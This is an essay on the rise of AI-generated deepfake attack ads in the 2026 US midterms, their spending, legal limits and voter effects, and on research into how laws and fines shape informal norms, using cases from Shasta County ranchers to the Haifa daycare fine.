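In the 2025 New York mayoral race, Andrew Cuomo used AI to show himself working as a subway conductor and a window washer, according to Axios' *An explosion of AI deepfakes is redefining American elections* (2026). FiftyPlusOne's *AI campaign ads are becoming more common* reports that his AI ads about his rival Zohran Mamdani drew widespread criticism.

In March 2026 the National Republican Senatorial Committee published an AI-generated video of James Talarico, a Democrat running for the Senate in Texas, reading aloud social media posts he had actually written. Both sides used AI in a Republican primary in Kentucky. An ad against Representative Thomas Massie showed him checking into a hotel and holding hands with two Democratic congresswomen, and an ad from his supporters showed his challenger abandoning President Trump in a foxhole.

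In June the conservative group Citizens for Sanity released a video of an AI-generated Talarico in a dress, singing about transgender children to the tune of "My Favorite Things". By October his opponent, Ken Paxton, had run an ad in which a fake Talarico writes in a Bible with a crayon and delivers an invented monologue on God and gender (Rogelberg, 2026, *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads*). Later that month the National Republican Congressional Committee, which campaigns for seats in the House, paid for an ad showing a North Carolina Democrat, Jamie Ager, hosting a "drag queen barn dance". *AI, Political Attack Ads, and the Erosion of Trust* (Bitzer, 2026) traces the scene to a costume festival that Ager's farm hosted in 2019.

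Democrats also used AI, though less often to fabricate statements by opponents. Jasmine Crockett, who ran in the Texas Senate primary, used it to make the crowd in one of her ads look bigger.

Many consultants still disapproved of deception. In an AAPC (2025) survey published in October 2025, 65 per cent said they were concerned about deepfakes that mislead voters. The survey also found that 86 per cent had used AI and a third used it daily, but those figures cover every use of AI, and most of it probably doesn't involve faking anyone. The association released a guide to state deepfake laws at the same time, with advice on disclosure. In its 2023 policy, it had told members that a disclaimer was no defence. The association can hold both positions, but a consultant with a deadline will probably follow the easier one and add a label where the law requires it.

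### What the totals count

The Wesleyan Media Project, a university group that tracks election advertising, found less than $50,000 of spending on AI ads in the 2024 campaigns. Its counts for 2026 grew quickly.

| Count published | AI ads found | Spending on them | Republican share of spending | Ads without an AI disclaimer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2026 | 33 | About $20 million | Somewhat below September's | – |
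| September 2026 | 164 | Just under $80 million | 83% | 69% |
| October 2026 | 220 | More than $137 million | 88% | More than 70% |

After the November elections, Loreben Tuquero of Poynter, a journalism institute, put spending on AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms at $187 million, more than 3,000 times the 2024 figure, and attributed 90 per cent of the ads to groups affiliated with the Republicans (Deck, 2026, *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*). The multiple is so large mainly because the 2024 figure was so small. Political advertisers spent $12.06 billion in the 2025–26 elections (Political Wire, 2026, *Midterm Political Ad Spending Hits Record $12.06 Billion*), so AI ads made up about 1.6 per cent of the total.

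Published counts of AI-generated political ads are too low because nobody can find all the ads. For *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026), the Wesleyan Media Project followed news reports, searched for AI disclaimers and looked for AI images in the ads it was already tracking. These methods can easily miss an ad with a convincing AI background and no disclaimer. The missed ads are therefore mostly undisclosed ones, so the share of AI ads without a disclaimer is probably higher than the published figures. Most of these undisclosed ads may still have been legal, since federal law doesn't require a disclaimer and many states don't either.

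Some of the growth during 2026 would have happened anyway. Campaigns spend most heavily in the last weeks before an election, so spending on almost any kind of ad rises between May and October.

The totals also mix very different uses of AI, since an ad counts in full whether AI supplied two seconds of a handshake or an entire fake speech. Rogelberg notes that uses range from replacing stock footage to generating a candidate's likeness. Some ads deceive nobody, such as a Maryland Democrat's, which showed AI-generated men in suits tossing golden basketballs at a fairground stall, and a Georgia Republican's, in which a rival inflates a hot air balloon with his breath.

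The video of Talarico reading his own posts is harder to classify. The words are his, but he only typed them, and somebody else chose the tone in which viewers see him say them. Under the AAPC's definition, much would depend on whether the committee meant viewers to think the recording was real. Paxton's invented monologue is much closer to what the board condemned.

A scene can also convey a falsehood even when it is too absurd to believe. Few people would think Talarico really sang in a dress, but in the song he seems to favour "changing the gender of all your offspring". He had said in an interview on 8 June that he opposes gender reassignment surgery for minors. Viewers who don't believe the scene may still remember the position as his. The $187 million therefore doesn't measure deception, and nobody can work out from it how much campaigns spent on fabricated speech.

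### Whether voters punish it

Americans say they dislike AI-generated political advertising. In a national survey for the AAPC's foundation, voters were uncomfortable with the most public-facing uses of AI (Greenwood 2026, *Voters Aren't Comfortable With the Most Public-Facing Uses of AI In Politics*). Bitzer cites a September survey in which Americans supported regulating AI-driven ads. But disapproval restrains a campaign only if the campaign loses votes over it, and the best-known experiments on the question suggest that it loses few.

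*Deceptive uses of Artificial Intelligence in elections strengthen support for AI ban* (Andreas Jungherr, Adrian Rauchfleisch and Alexander Wuttke, 2024) reports a representative survey and two experiments with 7,635 Americans in all. It divides campaigns' uses of AI into running the campaign, reaching voters and deceiving them. Survey respondents disliked most uses and objected most to deception. In the experiments, learning about deceptive uses made people more willing to halt AI development but did not substantially lower their opinion of the party involved.

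Judging by these results, a party that deceives keeps whatever it gains, while people resent AI in general rather than the party. Jungherr and his colleagues conclude that public opinion won't give parties enough reason to hold back, and that regulators need to oversee these uses.

The result may not generalize. Participants learned about deception in a survey, without weeks of criticism from opponents or fact-checkers. Most Americans have settled opinions of the two main parties, which one more piece of bad news is unlikely to change, but a little-known House candidate might lose more support. The experiments also took place before voters had seen many such ads.

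FiftyPlusOne argues that AI ads may well backfire, partly because Americans don't trust AI. According to Tech Times UK's *Voters Could See a Flood of AI Political Ads in US Midterms* (2026), Democrats were counting on this in 2026 and largely avoided fabricated attack videos. The campaigns provide little evidence either way. Cuomo lost to Mamdani after criticism of his ads, but he could easily have lost without them.

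Travis Ridout, the Wesleyan project's co-director, thinks the penalty for using AI in ads depends on the party. Republican leaders have spoken in favour of AI, so he expects Republican voters to react to AI ads neutrally or even favourably. If he is right, Republican and Democratic consultants can each judge their own voters correctly and make opposite decisions about the same ad.

The harm to voters' trust is harder to blame on anyone. Ridout worries that people will decide they can't know what is true and stop believing anything, which would hurt candidates who never faked a video. *AI is making it harder to trust your own eyes this election* (Walker, 2026) reports the same fear among other experts.

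### Copying a rival, or using a cheaper tool

Talarico had tried to ban political deepfakes through legislation, and then had to spend part of his campaign explaining that he had never said what Paxton's video showed. Zelly Martin, a communication researcher at the University of Tampa, told Tuquero that candidates will lose time to this that they should spend on their own message. Because a fake takes up the opponent's time, each side can be tempted to make one even if both would prefer that neither did. Parents face a similar collective-action problem over AI and schoolwork.

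Contrary to what that would suggest, Democrats on the whole didn't copy Republicans. In the Wesleyan project's September count, pro-Democratic sponsors accounted for 11 per cent of the AI ads and 14 per cent of the spending. Both parties faced the same temptation, but Democrats seem to have expected a harsher reaction, and many of their strategists were already wary of AI. Axios' *GOP campaigns go all-in on AI* (2026) mentions their concerns about privacy.

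The growth from almost nothing to $187 million in two years looks like tipping, and some evidence supports that reading. Campaigns had held back for fear of a bad reaction, and each ad that went unpunished gave others less reason to fear one. Isabel Linzer of the Center for Democracy & Technology told Tuquero that the Trump administration's use of AI imagery was "a really normalizing force".

But the tools became better and cheaper in the same two years, and every campaign got them at about the same time. Adrian Shelley of Public Citizen points out that faking an opponent this way used to take a film studio, and few candidates would have bothered. Spending would have jumped even if campaigns had ignored each other. The spread of AI ads also differs from the naming experiment, where a successful minority won over most or all of its group. Most Democratic campaigns did not take up AI ads, which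 remained a small part of all advertising.

Cheaper tools probably explain most of the rise, and how campaigns expected their own party's voters to react explains who used them. A critical mass may have formed among Republican campaigns, but the spending totals can't show whether it did. Researchers would need to know whether campaigns became more likely to run AI ads after an opponent or a neighbouring candidate in their own party had done so. Since the tools were available to everyone, a higher rate of use among these campaigns than among others would suggest copying.

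If the two parties settle on different habits, the norm will be harder to repair. In Ehret and colleagues' matching game, people turned down money to avoid choosing the other party's picture. Republican campaigns that come to see complaints about deepfakes as Democratic would have a partisan reason to ignore them, whatever they thought of deepfakes.

### State laws and the First Amendment

States have moved fastest. Twenty-six had passed laws on political deepfakes by the end of 2025, according to Route Fifty's *AI’s elections impact likely to grow next year, report warns* (2025), and FiftyPlusOne gives a later figure of at least 29. Some states ban deceptive AI content for a set period before an election, and others require a disclaimer. State laws also define what they regulate differently. In testimony to Vermont's legislature, Kuckuk (2025) listed five terms used in these laws, including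 "synthetic media" and "doctored media", and noted that some laws don't mention AI at all.

Texas's ban applies only in the 30 days before an election, when breaking it is a misdemeanour. Citizens for Sanity published its Talarico videos in June, nearly five months before the vote, so the ban did not apply when they came out. A Texas bill that would have required disclosure failed in 2025.

Oregon requires disclosure, and its Secretary of State's office has been investigating Jonathan Lockwood, a Republican who posted a series of AI videos while running for Congress. OPB (2026), the state's public broadcaster, calls the case a test of the two-year-old law. Lockwood had already lost his primary when OPB reported on the case in July, so any penalty would come too late for the voters who saw the videos, though it may still warn other candidates.

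Another limit of disclaimers, Ridout thinks, is that voters may absorb the misinformation in an ad even if they recognise it as AI-generated. The AAPC's board evidently had a similar worry when it refused to accept labels as an excuse.

Bans do more but run into the First Amendment, which strongly protects political speech, including parody. Courts have overturned deepfake laws in California and Hawaii because the laws lacked exemptions for satire, according to *AI Restrictions in Political Ads*, a briefing from the law firm Wiley. Most states do exempt satire, but almost any sponsor of a fake video can then call it a joke. Citizens for Sanity could plausibly say this of its song, which is a misleading parody.

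The same difficulty came up when Public Citizen asked the Federal Election Commission (FEC), which regulates federal campaign finance, to write a rule on deepfakes. Opponents argued that officials would struggle to tell misrepresentation from parody. They said a fake picture of Trump hugging Anthony Fauci, the former government health adviser, took too much context to judge. The FEC rejected the request in September 2024. Its chair, Sean Cooksey, said that a rule would exceed the commission's legal authority, according to The Regulatory Review's *Artificial Intelligence in Political Campaigns* (2024). The commission instead issued guidance that an existing law against fraudulently posing as another campaign applies to AI as it does to any other method. An attack ad that openly names its sponsor doesn't clearly fall under that law, however false its pictures are. In *The FEC has abdicated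 its responsibility*, the political reform group Issue One criticised the commission for failing to act.

Federal law still doesn't require campaigns to disclose AI use. Before the midterms, Democrats said they wanted to require it if they won control of Congress, which they take over in January 2027. A disclosure law would probably survive in court more easily than a ban, and it would cover the seven in ten AI ads that carried no label. But a campaign could still run a fabricated speech by its opponent if it added a disclosure in small print.

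## What formal rules do to informal norms

A law requiring political ads to disclose their use of AI would let officials punish campaigns that leave out the label. It could also change what campaigns and voters believe other people accept, which can reinforce the penalty or work against it. Researchers have studied this mostly outside AI, in cases such as same-sex marriage, parents who collect their children late from daycare, and disputes over stray cattle.

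### What people infer from a ruling

In June 2015 the US Supreme Court ruled that same-sex couples could marry nationwide. Tankard and Paluck (2017), in *The Effect of a Supreme Court Decision Regarding Gay Marriage*, surveyed the same 1,063 people five times around the decision. People's own views did not change, but right after the ruling they thought that more Americans supported same-sex marriage and that support would keep growing. According to Behavioral Scientist's *The Supreme Court Overturned Roe. Will Americans’ Views Toward Abortion Change?*, an article by Paluck's research group, this happened among both liberals and conservatives.

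Princeton University's *Supreme Court Rulings Can Signal a Shift in Societal Norms* (2017) describes an experiment run before the Court's ruling on same-sex marriage. Two researchers told some of 1,673 participants that experts expected a favourable ruling, and told others the opposite. Those who read the favourable prediction gave higher estimates of public support for same-sex marriage. In this experiment their own attitudes also became more favourable, so a ruling may sometimes change private views.

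When most students in a group chat object to sexual deepfakes but stay silent, a university rule against them could work much like a poll. Each student would learn that others object, even if the rule changed nobody's own opinion.

The public's reaction to a ruling may affect perceived norms more than the ruling itself. Paluck's group was following 3,000 people in May 2022, when a draft of the Supreme Court decision ending the constitutional right to abortion leaked. Again, their own opinions held steady, but their estimates of how many Americans supported legal abortion rose, even though the ruling went the other way. The group thinks people were responding to the protests and angry posts that followed the leak. Similarly, if a school bans sexual deepfakes and the loudest response in the class group chat mocks the ban, students may conclude that their classmates accept the images.

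It may also matter who makes the rule. Anti-gay bias fell faster in states that legalised same-sex marriage themselves, according to a study described in McGill Reporter's *Same-sex marriage legalization associated with reduced anti-gay bias in U.S*. Inverse reports that bias rose after the federal ruling in the 15 states that had not legalised it themselves. But an analysis reported in the Williams Institute's *The Effect of Same-Sex Marriage Policy on Mass Attitudes* (2016) found no large or lasting backlash among the general public. States that legalised early also differed from the others in many ways, so the evidence that people accept a local rule more readily is suggestive at best. *Creating and Enforcing Norms* (1999) concludes that governments have limited scope to steer norms because the effects are hard to predict.

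### Either side of a legal limit

Laws and norms often change together, so it is hard to tell which influenced the other. Lane, Nosenzo and Sonderegger (2021), in *Law and Norms*, addressed this problem by comparing how people judge behaviour just below and just above a legal limit. A driver with a blood alcohol level of 0.079 per cent is almost as dangerous as one with 0.081 per cent, but where the limit is 0.08, only the second is breaking the law. If people judge the second driver much more harshly, the law is the likely reason, because nothing else changes so abruptly at the limit.

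In an early version of Lane and colleagues (2023), 1,248 people in Britain read short descriptions of behaviour on either side of a legal limit and rated how acceptable it was. They were paid for matching other people's ratings, which gave them a reason to report the group's norm instead of their own opinion. Ratings dropped sharply at the legal limit for sex with minors, selling alcohol to minors and bringing undeclared cash into a country, but the drop was weak or absent for speeding and drink driving. Arbitrary limits unrelated to the law produced no drop. The published version covers 7,000 people in Britain, the United States and China and also finds that laws can change norms.

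Lane and colleagues have some evidence that a formal rule's effect on norms depends on how deliberate an offence seems and how well the authorities can detect it. If so, a conference rule that lets reviewers polish their text with a chatbot but not draft it will probably do little to change what reviewers think of drafting. Reviewers can break that rule without noticing, and organisers can't reliably tell when they have. A ban on generating sexual images of classmates has a better chance of changing attitudes, because people who do that do it deliberately.

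### A fine that doubled lateness

Gneezy and Rustichini (2000), in *A Fine is a Price*, studied ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, where some parents arrived after closing time and a teacher had to stay with the children. After four weeks of counting late arrivals, the researchers had six of the centres introduce a fine of 10 shekels (about $2.70) for each child whose parents were at least ten minutes late. Twelve weeks later, the centres dropped the fine without explanation. Averaging the figures across centres gives these results:

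| Period | Late arrivals a week, six centres with the fine | Late arrivals a week, four centres without it |
|---|---|---|
| Weeks 1–4, before the fine | 8.0 | 10.0 |
| Weeks 5–16, during the fine | 16.4 | 9.2 |
| Weeks 17–20, after the fine | 18.7 | 8.3 |

Gneezy and Rustichini think the fine gave parents information. Their contract did not mention lateness, so parents who were often late had to wonder whether the centre might eventually do something serious, such as expel their child. The fine suggested that 10 shekels was the worst that could happen, and parents still believed this after the centres dropped the fine. The study's title, "A Fine Is a Price", points to another explanation, that parents stopped seeing lateness as an imposition on the teacher and came to see it as a service they could buy.

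The study does not show that fines generally backfire. Gneezy and Rustichini expect that a very large fine would have stopped the lateness. A French city later had more success with a fine that rose with the length of the delay and the parents' income. The city involved parents in designing the scheme, explained it as a matter of fairness to staff and kept the option of excluding the child.

Both explanations apply to the misuse of AI. When X restricted Grok's image tool to paying users, some of them could reasonably have thought they were buying permission. After the single temporary suspension at Westfield High School, other students knew roughly what punishment to expect.

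A drawback of harsh penalties is that people may take them as a sign that few others would behave well without them. In *Laws and Norms*, Bénabou and Tirole (2025) model how laws express a society's values and conclude that the law should be softer when people learn from it how willing others are to contribute to the public good.

### Laws that need witnesses

A penalty also depends on somebody noticing the offence. *Social Norms and the Enforcement of Laws* (Acemoglu and Jackson, 2017) cites figures in which tips led to 42.2 per cent of initial detections of workplace fraud, while law enforcement agencies accounted for 2.2 per cent. The paper models how this affects laws that conflict with what people do.

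In the model, each person chooses how far to go in some harmful behaviour, such as evading tax, and is then paired with a partner at random. The law sets an upper limit. Someone over the limit pays a fine if officials happen to notice or if the partner reports it. People within the limit want to report a partner who exceeds it, because they suffer from the behaviour and from the mismatch with their own. People who are themselves over the limit stay silent, since an investigation would expose them too. If officials notice a share *η* of pairs on their own and a share *s* of the population obeys the law, a law-breaker's chance of a fine is:

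*η* + (1 − *η*)*s*

Suppose a university notices 5 per cent of offences on its own. If 90 per cent of students obey the rule, an offender's chance of punishment is 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.9, or about 90 per cent. If only 20 per cent obey it, the chance is 24 per cent. The same rule and penalty can therefore lead to full compliance or widespread violation, depending on what people expect of one another.

A stricter limit turns some people who were obeying the law into offenders, who can no longer report others. If a government abruptly makes a law much stricter than what most people do, violations can snowball. Gradual tightening works better in the model, because each step leaves enough law-abiding people to enforce the law and shifts the norm before the next step.

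An overly strict rule can also weaken the enforcement of other rules. If a school forbids every use of AI, most of its students will break the rule, and a student who has asked a chatbot to explain a theorem then has a reason not to report a classmate who handed in an essay written entirely by a chatbot. If the school allows explanations and forbids copying, she can report the copying safely. The model also implies that people report less where offenders mostly deal with one another, as smugglers and members of the deepfake forums do.

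The model is theoretical, and a determined enough government can overcome the central problem it describes. Acemoglu and Jackson mention the civil rights laws, which conflicted with the norms of many white Southerners in the 1960s. Federal enforcement nevertheless changed those norms fundamentally.

### Ranchers, whalers and shared resources

Some groups keep order with little help from the state. In 1982 the legal scholar Robert Ellickson interviewed rural residents of Shasta County, California, about cattle that stray onto other people's land. Owners were legally liable for the damage in some parts of the county and usually not in others. *Of Coase and Cattle* (Ellickson, 1986) found that this made no apparent difference to how residents dealt with stray cattle. Wherever they lived, nearly everyone thought that owners should control their animals and that neighbours should put up with minor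 damage. They also kept a rough mental account of who owed whom, which could include help with fences or water as well as cattle.

Gossip was the mildest punishment for a careless cattle owner, and it usually worked because families expected to stay for generations. If it failed, people felt entitled to go further. Two residents had shot trespassing cattle, and one rancher said he had castrated a neighbour's bull. Informal sanctions can be brutal, and nobody hears the accused person's side first.

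Formal rules mattered in Shasta County mainly for people whom reproach did not affect. Gossip failed with a rancher whom Ellickson calls Frank Ellis, who had lived in the county for about a decade and did not care what his neighbours or the other ranchers thought of him. Residents complained to a county official, who threatened to support a change in the law unless Ellis built a fence. One neighbour sued and settled for $400.

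In *A Hypothesis of Wealth-Maximizing Norms*, Ellickson (1989) argues that groups tend to develop norms that leave their members better off overall when they are *close-knit*, meaning that members have continuing relationships that give them enough power and information to control one another informally. Whalers in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries were close-knit even though they worked on every ocean, because captains came from a few small ports and often met at sea. Without any government, they settled who owned a whale that one ship had harpooned and another had caught. In the Greenland fishery, a whale belonged to a ship as long as a line connected the two, which left little to argue about. American whalers went to court more often once their industry began to decline, which Ellickson takes as slight evidence that they expected fewer dealings with one another in future.

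Those rules settled who owned a whale but did not limit how many the ships could kill. A norm that serves a group's members can leave outsiders unprotected. The women depicted on the deepfake forums, for example, have no say in the forums' rules.

Elinor Ostrom studied communities that share fisheries, forests, pastures and irrigation systems. Her chapter in Ingram and Hong's *Property Rights and Land Policies* (2009) recounts how she compared arrangements that had lasted, some of them for centuries, with others that had failed. She could find no specific rule that the successes had in common, so she looked for more general features and published eight in 1990:

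- It is clear who may use the resource and where it ends.
- People's benefits are in proportion to what they contribute.
- Most of those affected by the rules can help to change them.
- Monitors are users themselves or answer to the users.
- Penalties start small and increase with the seriousness of the offence.
- People can settle disputes quickly and cheaply.
- The government lets the group organise itself.
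- Large systems have several layers, with small groups inside bigger ones.

Of 33 later studies that tested Ostrom's principles, 24 supported them moderately or strongly and one contradicted them strongly. Critics say the principles leave out other influences, such as group size and how much members depend on the resource. Ostrom replies that those influences help explain whether a group organises at all, whereas the principles concern whether its arrangements last.

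Ostrom was surprised that small penalties worked, because they were often far smaller than the gain from breaking the rule. She came to see the first penalty as a way for the offender to learn that somebody noticed, and for everyone else to learn that they are not the only ones obeying. The Haifa fine was small too, but it stayed the same however often a parent was late, and the parents had no part in setting it. This suggests that a mild first penalty works when people expect a harsher one for a repeat offence.

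### When informal sanction should be enough

Taken together, this research suggests that a group can rely on informal sanction when five conditions hold.

- The act is visible, because nobody can reproach someone for a thing they don't know about. Both Ellickson's close-knit groups and Ostrom's monitors depend on this.
- The group knows who did it and will deal with that person again. Gossip worked on families who planned to stay in Shasta County.
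- Most of the group disapproves and expects others to disapprove. Otherwise, as in Acemoglu and Jackson's model, few people will help to enforce the rule.
- Objecting is cheap. In Shasta County, a phone call about a stray cow counted as a favour to its owner.
- Abstaining puts nobody at a disadvantage. Ostrom found that people keep to costly rules if they believe most others do too, and few groups sustain that belief without monitoring.

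The table applies these conditions to the seven cases. A cell with a reason after the colon is one that decides the outcome.

| Case | Act is visible | Offender is known and will be met again | Group disapproves | Objecting is cheap | Abstaining costs nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual deepfakes of classmates | Partly | Yes | Yes | No: an objector risks a friendship or retaliation | Yes |
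| Grok on X | Yes | No: few accounts show a face or a first name, and users rarely meet the target | Mostly | Partly | Yes |
| Deepfake forums | Yes, to members | Rarely | No: members praise and teach one another, and critics can leave | Few members want to | Mostly |
| AI in coursework | No: students copy in private | Yes | Copying, yes; other uses, divided | No | No: honest students lose marks to those who copy |
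| AI-written peer reviews | No: a review rarely shows how its author wrote it | Not to the paper's authors | Divided | Partly | No, it takes time |
| Wikipedia and open source | Mostly | Regulars yes, strangers no: a stranger can return under a new account | Yes, of unchecked AI work | Partly | Mostly |
| Political advertising | Mostly | Mostly | Weakly: voters object but seldom change their vote | Yes | No: a rival who fakes a video may gain |

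Each of the seven cases fails at least one of the five conditions, so informal sanctions should not be enough in any of them. People have turned to formal rules in all seven. Only the regular members of Wikipedia and open-source projects come close to meeting all five conditions.

The table can also help a school choose a remedy. A school that wants classmates to speak up has to make objecting safer. Princeton instead put supervisors in exam rooms. Unlike stronger disapproval alone, this makes copying visible and removes much of the disadvantage of being honest.

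### Where the cases don't fit

Coursework contradicts the five conditions most clearly. Students can copy unseen and gain by it, so copying should be nearly universal, yet even surveys designed to reduce embarrassment find that only a minority cheat with AI. Many students presumably want to learn, think copying is wrong or fear official punishment. The conditions are a better guide to whether peers can restrain people who are tempted than to how many people are tempted.

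Political campaigns also behaved better in some cases than the table predicts. Most refrained from misusing generative AI in 2024, as Democrats largely did again in 2026, although restraint could put them at a disadvantage. The disapproval people expect from those they depend on can be strong enough to outweigh the advantage a rival would gain.

The ban at ICML 2026 also had some effect, although reviewers could break it with little risk of discovery. The conference had threatened penalties, so the effect can't be attributed to informal sanction alone.

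Wikipedia meets the conditions better than any other case, yet its editors wrote binding rules and gave volunteers the power to delete text. One explanation is that the rules are mainly for strangers, who don't care what editors think of them. Another is that although every edit is public, readers often can't tell whether a chatbot wrote it.

Most teenagers don't make sexual deepfakes of their classmates, probably in part because other teenagers disapprove. But their classmates are still exposed to the few who do.

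The table is a rough test because several cells depend on judgement calls, such as whether voters really disapprove of an advertisement if they complain about it but vote as they always have.

### Users, platforms and tool makers

Formal rules can apply to the people who misuse AI, the platforms where the results appear or the companies that make the tools. Enforcing some of these rules takes more help from witnesses than enforcing others.

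Rules on users depend the most on people reporting violations, because the authorities rarely see a student paste in an essay or a boy upload a classmate's photograph. The conditions that weaken informal sanctions also weaken reporting. A classmate who is afraid to object in the chat may be nearly as afraid to give evidence, and a forum member who admires the pictures will neither object nor report them. Some rules give peers a reason to report, such as ICML's, which also penalised a rule-breaker's co-authors.

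Rules on platforms depend less on informal norms. The removal duty in the TAKE IT DOWN Act applies whether or not other users object, although the person depicted still has to find the picture and ask for its removal. A platform can also use its own records to suspend repeat offenders without waiting for a complaint.

A rule on tool makers doesn't depend on peer disapproval. An official can check whether an app will undress people by testing it on a photograph of a consenting adult volunteer. The company is identifiable, can pay a fine and can't escape it by opening a new account, so the regulator can expect to deal with the same offender again. One change to the software also applies to every user at once, including those whose friends approve of misuse. X's restrictions on Grok, for example, seem to have done more to curb misuse within days than two weeks of public anger had.

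Officials can't test everything from outside a company. Its employees would be the first to know if it trained its model carelessly or switched off a safeguard for some customers. In a laboratory experiment on law-breaking that benefits a firm at the public's expense, Butler, Serra and Spagnolo (2017), in *Motivating Whistleblowers*, found that financial rewards made people significantly more likely to report it. The rewards did not substantially weaken the motivation people felt from how others might judge them. A reward scheme for employees of AI companies would use the same kind of incentive.

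Supplier rules work best where the output is wrong no matter who asks for it, as with sexual deepfakes. They work poorly for coursework and peer review, because the same text can be a legitimate draft for an office worker and cheating for a student, and a chatbot usually can't tell which of them is asking. In those cases the rule has to come from the institution that knows the setting, such as a university that moves its exams into a supervised room. Political advertising is harder still, because a tool that refuses to imitate politicians would also block satire.

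Governments also can't act directly against some suppliers. Nudification sites can operate from countries that don't cooperate, and people can run freely available image models on their own computers, where no company can change the software. In these cases, governments have to rely on hosting companies, payment services, app stores and search engines, or go back to pursuing users.

### The costs of formal rules

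As a rule reduces misuse, the share of accusations that are false may rise. Suppose that 80 of 1,000 essays are copied from a chatbot, and that a detector catches 90 per cent of those and wrongly flags 3 per cent of the honest ones. It flags 72 copied essays and about 28 honest ones, so more than a quarter of the accusations are wrong. If the rule then reduces copying to 20 essays, the same detector flags 18 copied essays and about 29 honest ones, and most of the accusations are wrong. ICML's hidden instructions largely avoided this problem but missed most rule-breakers.

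Informal accusations can be just as mistaken, and a student wrongly suspected by classmates has nobody to appeal to. A formal procedure can require evidence beyond a detector's score and let the accused answer it. Without such a procedure, a formal rule only lets an institution punish people on the basis of rumour. The successful communities Ostrom studied similarly had quick, accessible ways of settling disputes.

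Rules also discourage legitimate uses. A complete ban on AI would have prevented some real discoveries at curl, and reviewers who draft in another language lose a useful tool when a conference forbids translation. The TAKE IT DOWN Act encourages platforms to remove pictures when in doubt, including lawful ones. If Lane and colleagues are right that a legal limit can create disapproval where there was little before, a rule that is too broad may also attach shame to harmless uses. Students who already hide permitted uses of AI would then have more reason to hide them.

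The effects of a badly designed rule can be hard to undo. In Haifa, lateness stayed high for the remaining four weeks of the study after the centres dropped the fine. If a school tries a small fine for AI cheating and then drops it, students might keep seeing cheating as something they can pay for, so it would be wise to test the fine in a few classes first.

The remaining drawback is that rules can displace misuse. Users of MrDeepfakes and Grok, for example, had other places to go. A rule can still make the images less visible to bystanders, and the effort of moving probably deters people who joined in only because a tool was free and took one reply to use. It does less to deter committed users, who will look for another tool, and the women they depict may then find it harder to learn that the pictures exist.
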